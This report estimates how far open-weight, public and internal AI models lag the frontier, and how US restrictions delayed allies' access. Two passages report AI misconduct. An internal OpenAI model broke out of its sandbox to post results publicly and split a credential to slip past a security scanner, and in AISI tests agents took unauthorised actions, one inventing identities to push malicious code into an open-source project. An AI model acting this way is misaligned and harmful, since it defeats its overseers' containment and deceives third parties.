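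AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the long test as weaker evidence. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. If the cause is planning, the longer lag would apply to any job a model has to do alone over many hours, and recipients would most want a frontier model for those jobs.

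Open-weight models' lower prices make up for some of their lag. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A recipient could give V4 Pro about 70 tries at the network for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra tries would help if the model sometimes succeeds and the recipient can easily check the result, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

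AISI's overall range of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. 4o4-ai reports that a study of cyber time horizons put Z.ai's earlier GLM-5 5.7 months behind the frontier. So the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. But the 17-benchmark comparison found that the gap for AI in general was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Both could be right, since developers may have concentrated on hacking and coding. Long-run trends are also hard to measure with a fixed set of tests because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*.

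### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) used two independent indexes to calculate how far K3 was behind. The lag was about a month and a half on Artificial Analysis's index and about five months on a preliminary estimate of K3's ECI. For a few days after the announcement, it had looked as if the gap might have closed, because K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Anthropic's newer Fable 5 on 12.

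More than half the weight of Artificial Analysis's index goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 does well. ECI draws on a wider range of tests, including FrontierMath, where K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. scaling01 therefore prefers ECI for general capability and treats the other index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Mowshowitz (thezvi) estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the lag was at least four months and probably six. Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort in its own tests, and K3 typically used much more text per answer than the American models did in similar tests.

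*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a large gap between K3 and the best models but gives no lag in months. In The Last Ones, a network attack test, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most capable models. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

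Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a month later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That would mean it doesn't lag behind either model. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the cyber version of Epoch's index and found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models.

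Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first AI able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help, and by late September GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about open-weight competitors, but researchers at Epoch AI independently used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*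 (2026).

The newest general figures come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, who used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a scale meant for comparing models over time. Raschka gives these time lags behind the public frontier:

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
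| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken it, so the lag had grown from 64 days to 93. Ergo, released on 1 December, is the best American open-weight model. Ergo's lag matters to recipients that won't use Chinese models, perhaps because their suppliers forbid it.

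A recipient comparing offers could reasonably assume that open-weight models lag the frontier by three to six months on general work and somewhat more on long or unusual tasks. A guarantee with a one-year lag would be worse on nearly every measure than an open-weight model the recipient could download for free. A guarantee with a three-month lag would offer little advantage over open-weight models on public benchmarks but a lead of several months on private ones.

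### Will the gap last?

All these lags are measured backward, from an open-weight model to the closed model it has matched. A recipient also needs to know how long it will be before it can download a model as good as today's frontier. That wait differs from the measured lag when the frontier has just made a large jump that no open-weight model has matched.

Mythos Preview was such a jump. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161 and, by extending the trend in Chinese models' scores, forecasts that they will reach that level in March 2027. That would be 11 months after Mythos Preview appeared, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. Extending the trend for Moonshot's models alone gives late December 2026, a lag of between eight and nine months. Both lags are much longer than K3's five-month lag in July. If these forecasts are right, a guarantee with a six-month lag would give a recipient access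 to Mythos-level models months before it could download them.

Catch-up may already be faster than forecast. scaling01 rates Fable 5 about level with Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the later Fable 5.1 in November, seven months after Mythos Preview came out. But that match was on the Progress Index, and K3 had looked closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's scales than on ECI. The choice of scale affects the long-term forecast even more. In scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's main index but never do on ECI. Neither forecast deserves much weight, since both assume that every developer's circumstances will stay the same.

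The cost of keeping up is rising. Moonshot's K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4. Moonshot priced it at roughly $12 per million *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models process. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) compares that price to those of Anthropic's mid-tier models rather than to Moonshot's earlier discounts. A developer that needs to recover large training costs has less reason to publish weights that let other companies sell the same model.

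Some developers show signs of holding back their weights. Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025, but Epoch lists its later Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Moonshot released K3's weights 11 days after the model itself, and Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. So far this has made little difference to people who download models. CAISI described GLM-5.3 as open-weight within about five weeks of its announcement, and less than a month after Qwen 3.6 Plus came out, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher.

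There is also evidence that catching up doesn't always take a bigger model. According to Z.ai's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from *post-training*, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning. The simplest explanation, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, is that Z.ai is very good at its work, having spent more years on one line of models than almost any competitor. Labs behind the frontier can also see which approaches have already worked, and some train on the outputs of leading models. None of these advantages depends on matching the leaders' spending, so the gap could stay at a few months even as the frontier becomes more expensive.

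The larger risk for a recipient is that Chinese developers stop publishing weights altogether. The recipient would keep the models it had already downloaded, but they would fall further behind the frontier each day until an open-weight model from another country overtook them. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so the lag between open-weight models and the frontier would roughly double, to about six months.

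## How far ahead are developers' internal models?

The previous section's lags start from the public frontier, which is itself behind the models developers keep for their own staff. In the best-documented cases, ordinary customers waited two to six months for capabilities a developer's staff already had. Some internal models never go on sale.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives unusually exact dates. Early results in training were so strong that the company, for the first time, spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, in case it damaged internal systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, 42 days later, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to a small group of partners that maintain important software, and only for defensive cybersecurity.

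The date on which everyone else caught up depends on what counts as comparable:

| What became available | Who could use it | Date | Days after 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Selected partners | 7 April | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, with a similar ECI | Any customer | 23 April | 58 |
| Fable 5, without most cyber and biology skills | Any customer | 9 June | 105 |
| Fable 5.1, which can search source code for security flaws | Any customer | 1 September | 189 |

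The 58-day figure is the roughest, because Epoch's score for GPT-5.5 Pro and scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview are less than a point apart and may come from different versions of the index.

The 105-day figure compares two models from the same developer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two share the same weights, and Mythos 5 does modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests. But Fable 5 has *classifiers*, filters that detect requests about cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic's apps send those requests to the older Opus 4.8. The June release was therefore of little use to a cyber-defence agency, even before the American government took Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks.

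According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model lets any customer look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks other risky requests. Later that month, Anthropic's researchers found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was strong at building attacks. The public may therefore have been able to download a model with that skill for free before Anthropic offered one without restrictions on it.

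The starting date is also debatable. Anthropic kept training the model after 24 February, so the version its staff first used was weaker than the one partners received. But the researchers training the model presumably had it before other staff did. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* counts from the same date and gets "4 months and counting", because it doesn't treat partner access or the restricted Fable 5 as a public release of Mythos.

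### Ordinary releases

Although Mythos Preview was an unusual model, developers normally use a model internally before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release in March 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally before release.

Developers rarely publish the date on which internal use began. They do sometimes publish the date on which outside safety testers got a copy, and the developer must have had the model for at least that long. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected such dates with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the results. They give these minimum gaps:

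| Model | Outside testers had a version by | Public release | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 2.5 months |
| o1-mini | 28 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
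| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |

The true gaps could be much longer. A developer that used a model for three months and then gave testers a week with it would appear here with a gap of about a week. Testers also often get an unfinished version, so part of each gap is time when the model was still improving.

### Model 2

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report, one of its regular assessments of the dangers its models pose, which described two unreleased models. Model 1 is about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, generating data and autonomous work. Anthropic found it a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but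 a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

The size of the lead depends on the test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index. If a point means the same on both scales, that is five to six weeks of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for public models. thezvi suspects the figure is too low, because Anthropic had little reason to give an in-house model a full set of general skills.

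Model 2's lead was larger on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. It scored 62.8 percent, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8, which is 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5, so a gap of that size probably doesn't mean much. A 12.5-point gap is more likely to reflect a real difference. Model 2 may therefore be only slightly better than Mythos 5 at most things but a good deal better at helping to build the next model.

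An access guarantee that measures lag from release dates would never cover Model 2, because it has no release date. A supplier could give the recipient Fable 5 on the day it came out and report a lag of zero, while the developer's own staff used a better model.

For models that are eventually released, a delay counted from release leaves out the earlier months of internal use. If a guarantee promised each capability level six months after its release, Fable 5 would be due on 9 December. By then, Anthropic's staff would have had comparable capability for nine and a half months. The supplier could lengthen this gap by postponing releases, without breaking the guarantee.

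In this case the damage might have been small. Model 2 existed by 15 July, the last date the Risk Report covers, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 48 days after that date. The summary of Fable 5.1's system card compares it with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it beats on most tests, but not with Model 2. On the ECI, Lee's figure for Fable 5.1 is about three points above scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. That is twice Model 2's lead over Mythos 5, so Fable 5.1 had probably overtaken Model 2 in general capability. It is less clear that Fable 5.1 was as useful to researchers as Model 2.

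### Proofs from models nobody can buy

Mathematical proofs also give outsiders evidence of what developers' internal models can do, because anyone with the training can check a proof without access to the model that found it.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old claim about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model built to work by itself for very long periods. By 20 July OpenAI had tried the model internally, paused access after it misbehaved, and restored limited access under closer monitoring, but still hadn't released it. The gap between the announcement and public release was therefore at least two months.

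On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger batch of results from an internal frontier model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, counted 722 papers in the batch. Customers could already use GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol by then. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working to release the internal model responsibly. Seven weeks later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, still described that model as unreleased. Mills also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

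Neither company seems to have named a released model that is as good at mathematics as these were, so the cases give only minimum gaps. They also show the models at their best, since a proof establishes that a model succeeded at least once, perhaps with expert guidance and a lot of computing power. A public model might have produced some of the same results under the same conditions.

OpenAI's figures make it unlikely that computing power alone explains the October results. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which customers can buy. This average may leave out failed attempts, and the hardest problems could have taken far more. Still, if customers could have proved hundreds of new theorems by running ChatGPT Pro for a few hours on each, some of them would probably have done so.

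### Where the time goes

Part of the gap exists because internal models can be unfinished. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that staff can start using a model before its post-training is complete, and that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development. Problems at this stage delay the release without necessarily stopping internal use. Anthropic paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on pre-release models for several weeks after security incidents in its own tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

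Outside safety testing adds less time to the gap than one might expect. In miclchen's list, testers usually had a model for between three working days and four weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so following it would lengthen the gap for many of these models.

Building safeguards can take longer. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, it planned to use what it learned to design safeguards for later models. Two months later, it released Fable 5 with new classifiers. It was also training a new model during those months, so safeguards can't account for all of the delay. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

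A recipient could not have predicted the Mythos delay from Anthropic's published rules. The company notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic based the decision on its own judgement of the model's hacking skills, and another developer might have decided differently.

A developer can keep a model internal permanently. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, because selling the large model would be uneconomical and competitors could train on its answers. A developer can also get better results than its customers from the same model. Charnock and colleagues observe that a model becomes much more capable with more computing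 power to work on a problem, and a developer can give its own researchers far more computing power than a customer could afford.

Governments widen the gap when they regulate releases but not internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* cites the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which require developers to assess risks before a public release, and the American restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. California's law also requires developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but their staff can start using a model before a release review.

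### Finished models and experiments

A recipient has a much better claim to a finished model than to an experiment. Mythos Preview was a finished model. Anthropic completed its training, tested and documented it, gave it to partners, and chose to keep it from everyone else. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2, by contrast, is one of many exploratory versions it trains and evaluates without intending to release. In its account of the security incidents, Anthropic also mentions an "internal research test model".

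OpenAI's unit distance model shows why a recipient might not want an experimental model. During one test, OpenAI instructed it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website. In another case, a security scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two pieces that the scanner wouldn't recognise and rejoined them later. A ministry that received this model in May would have had a system on its network that was excellent at mathematics but ignored security rules. OpenAI used these failures to build new tests and a monitor that can pause the model, so at least some of the delay made the model safer to use.

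But a supplier could call almost any model an experiment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds the same weakness in current law, where an unclear distinction between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" lets companies run operational systems internally without any obligations. A guarantee that exempted research models would probably exempt Model 2, even though Anthropic's staff relied on it every day.

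Charnock and colleagues offer a definition based on use, which would be harder to evade. They count any model that a developer uses for *privileged tasks*, such as AI research, evaluating other models or producing training data, whether or not outsiders can use it too. Model 2 qualifies. A test model that staff abandoned after a week would count only if they had used it for such tasks. If a guarantee used this definition, the lag would start when the developer's staff began using a model for privileged tasks, but the recipient would need some way of finding out when that happened.

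### Estimating the lead

Nobody appears to have published a systematic estimate of how far ahead internal models are. Epoch AI scores only models with enough public benchmark results, which leaves out most unreleased ones. The AECI covers Anthropic's internal models, but outsiders can't use it to compare them with OpenAI's. Even Anthropic was less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than of its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

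The known cases are also a poor sample because they all come from two companies, which decided what to disclose. A developer has good reason to announce a famous proof and little reason to announce that it has a better coding model than its competitors. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on internal models, and the laws that require some reporting don't specify what developers must reveal.

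Evidence on the size of the lead is limited and conflicting. By Anthropic's own index, the lead was little more than a month in the summer of 2026. In November, Mills' sources described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than anything on sale. The lead may have grown in between. The sources are more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies, but they are anonymous, many of them are alarmed about safety, and Mills gives no test scores. The mathematical results support their account, but only in that field.

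A negotiator could reasonably assume that the public frontier is one to four months behind the internal one in general capability, and about six months behind in skills that developers restrict, such as hacking. Open-weight models, which are three to six months behind the public frontier, would then be four to ten months behind the internal one.

The gap could also become permanent. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Interviewees also named pressures against keeping models internal, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Even so, Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models. One option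 is to sell products for business or science that use a model without giving customers the model itself. If releases stopped, a supplier could keep a promise of "the best released model" for years while providing the same ageing one.

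## How late do new models reach other countries?

The delays in the previous section affect every outside customer, and foreign customers may then have to wait longer than American ones. Until 2026 there was usually no extra wait, at least in Europe. But in June 2026 the American government cut foreigners off from two of the best models overnight.

### Eight years of releases

The best evidence on the earlier period is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

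The best models almost always reached Britain and the EU without delay. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited once, for the Claude 3 Opus web app, which Anthropic released there 71 days after its American launch. European programmers could use the model through the API from the first day, so a ministry with its own software team wouldn't have been behind.

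The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release, apparently counting a model twice if it was late in both markets. They attribute 56 mainly to regulation, above all data protection law as applied to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more problems than text models. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but the EU enforced its version more aggressively and was slower to explain how it applied to language models. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

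Most of these delays therefore came from the customers' side. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to take such delays into account when they write AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). A supplier under an access guarantee would reasonably refuse blame for a delay caused by the recipient's own law, so the agreement would have to specify whether those days count against the supplier.

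The study shows clearly how often companies treated Europe differently at launch. It is less informative about how long Europeans waited, because its percentages combine short delays with models that never arrived, and count a minor update the same as a flagship model. The causes it lists are tentative because the researchers inferred them from public sources, and a company short of chips may prefer to blame a regulator. The EU and Britain are large, rich markets, so the figures may be too optimistic for a smaller country.

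The study's biggest limitation for an access guarantee is that it measures delay from the American public release. It therefore misses delays that Americans also face, as well as models that only selected organisations can use, such as Mythos Preview. The study found no delays to publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, but it suggested that American security concerns had already become a greater barrier than European regulation.

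### April to July 2026

About 50 partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the new countries. Organisations in those countries got access at least 56 days after the first partners and 98 days after Anthropic's own staff. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

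On the same day, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the review can last up to 30 days. The limit was reportedly going to be 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that under the order, the American government sees a model before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold determines which models qualify. A review delays American and foreign customers equally, but each one could leave an allied government up to 30 days behind the American government.

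On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone to ensure it complied. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the method had found only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

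Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 organisations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Chatham House notes that all of them were American. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

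Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. The Free Press Journal reports that Mythos 5 came back only for the American organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed which foreign partners could have it. These discussions seem to have gone slowly. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 was restricted to selected American organisations and that its successor, Mythos 5.1, still had the same restriction on 10 September.

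OpenAI also delayed its planned broad launch of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners. OpenAI told the government who the partners were, and the risk consultancy RANE (2026) describes them as vetted by the government. OpenAI objected to this process becoming the long-term default. The government had cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

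The table gives the lag that each restriction imposed on allies, calculated from these dates.

| Restriction | Who had access first | Who waited | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from 7 April | About 50 partners | Organisations in the countries added on 2 June | At least 56 days |
| Executive order, 2 June | American government | Allied governments | Up to 30 days per model |
| Fable 5 switched off, 12 June to 1 July | Nobody | All customers, including Americans | None behind Americans, but 19 days without the model |
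| Mythos 5, from 26 June | More than 100 American organisations | Foreign Glasswing partners | At least 76 days, if none got access before 10 September |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | A small group of vetted partners | Everyone else, including most Americans | At least 12 days |

Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 was the most dramatic restriction, but it did not put allies furthest behind. Americans lost the model too, and everyone could still use GPT-5.5 Pro, which was roughly level with Fable 5 on the ECI. If an access guarantee had set a maximum gap in ECI points, the supplier might not have broken it on 12 June.

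The Mythos 5 restriction got less attention but did more to create a gap in access between Americans and allies. For at least ten weeks, an American power company could apparently search its systems for security flaws with a better model than a German power company could. The release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

### The "trusted partners" scheme

The June directive made no exception for allies, and G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days later. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes talks, mainly with Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of trusted partners from the ban. Diplomats had not settled whether the partners would be countries or companies. If a country is the partner, its government can decide which hospitals and ministries need the model most, but if the partners are companies,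 the supplier decides, and a country's access may be limited to one bank and one telecoms operator.

French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress on broadening access within weeks. He argued that wider access was in America's own interest because nobody would buy American AI that could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). But the leaders' joint statement on 17 June only asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. At a lunch with the leaders, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Their proposal produced nothing binding either, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

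The scheme seems to have faded after that. Once the government lifted the ban on 30 June, allies no longer needed an exemption. The term "trusted partner" was still used, but for an American programme that gives early access to unreleased models. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as highly sought after and the programme as poorly understood. On 1 July the EU was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, which it had been offered in early June and lost within days. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

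### Britain's early access

Britain had better access than most allies because its testers at AISI evaluated American models before their release. In September Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. This was the first time it had done so with any model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted AISI's access to Mythos 5.1 after the White House asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in late September to stop sharing new models with AISI. The White House reportedly argued that the companies were American and the United States should test their models first. But Kelly had already reported the restriction on 9 September, so either the White House had made the request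 earlier or Anthropic had its own reasons.

Anthropic had a possible reason for the delay. Some weeks earlier, AISI had reported on a series of cyber tests in which it gave AI agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Ticong reports that Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. AISI may therefore have been waiting because of a security review, a political request or both.

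On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). That was about 40 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. The reversal allows developers to share models with AISI but doesn't require them to. AISI's early access still depends on the goodwill of the companies and the White House, and it had lost the support of both within a few weeks.

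### What the American framework leaves open

Outsiders can't check what the current American rules promise allies, because the government hasn't published them. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework required by the June executive order. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That last question was still open even though the Telegraph had reported the British reversal two days earlier.

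It is also unclear who decides. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC report. The Center for American Progress, a think tank highly critical of the administration, calls the arrangement a licensing system that is voluntary in name only, although the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But OpenAI had good reason to treat the government's request about GPT-5.6 as more than a suggestion, because Anthropic's best models had just been taken off the market.

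To estimate its lag, an ally would need to know whether the 30-day review can be repeated or extended, and whether its own organisations can become trusted partners. If they can't, every covered model could reach American companies first. Because the threshold is classified, the ally also can't tell in advance which models will be late.

### Delay, withdrawal and who makes the promise

Delays for allies had been rare and usually due to their own regulations, but then became sudden and dependent on politics in Washington. The average delay may still be short, but a recipient has to plan for the longest one. If a treaty set a 90-day lag but let the supplier pause deliveries indefinitely on security grounds, there would be no maximum delay. Capping the pauses at 60 days in total for each model would let the recipient plan for a maximum of 150 days.

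A guarantee also has to cover withdrawal. When a supplier withdraws a model already in use, the recipient immediately falls back to an older one, and software built around the newer model may stop working. A clause about delivery dates would not have helped on 12 June, because Anthropic had already delivered Fable 5. Axios reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again after it lifted the controls.

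The promise would have to come from the supplier's government, since a developer can't keep it on its own. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied. RUSI notes that Microsoft has told European customers it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services. But a full court case could easily last longer than the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable. The government's promise would also have to cover export controls explicitly. The executive order of 2 June disclaimed any licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under separate powers.

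Some evidence suggests that commercial interests keep cut-offs short. The June controls lasted less than three weeks, and Brookings points out that they undermined the administration's plan to spread American AI abroad. But The Next Web credits Anthropic's security commitments with ending the controls, and there is little sign that allied pressure had much effect. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Leicht expects some foreign customers to keep Chinese open-weight models as a backup, but doubts that this will worry Washington, because no other country is close to America in data centres or chip production.

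Allies can also respond by building their own models. RUSI describes a new coalition of British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and a European Commission package to support home-grown AI. The British plan may well fail, but it gives Britain a fallback and perhaps a little leverage. A recipient under an access guarantee would have promised not to build its own frontier model, so it would need much firmer protection against a cut-off than America's allies had in June 2026.

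## How fast does access to an older model lose value?

A model that a recipient gets six months late can still do everything it could do when it was new. How much the delay matters depends on the job. A school that wants a mathematics tutor loses little by waiting, but a bank's security team could lose a lot, because the people attacking the bank may not have to wait.

### Absolute and competitive uses

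The school's use is *absolute*, meaning that the benefit depends only on how well the model does the job. Translation and routine diagnosis are also absolute uses. A model that explains fractions well in January will explain them equally well in December, whatever foreign schools are using by then. The bank's use is *competitive*, because the benefit depends on what rivals' models can do. Financial trading, AI research and export industries are competitive too. A trading firm profits from a mispriced share only if it spots it before other firms do. Leicht points out that high-frequency traders already pay for enormous infrastructure to gain microseconds.

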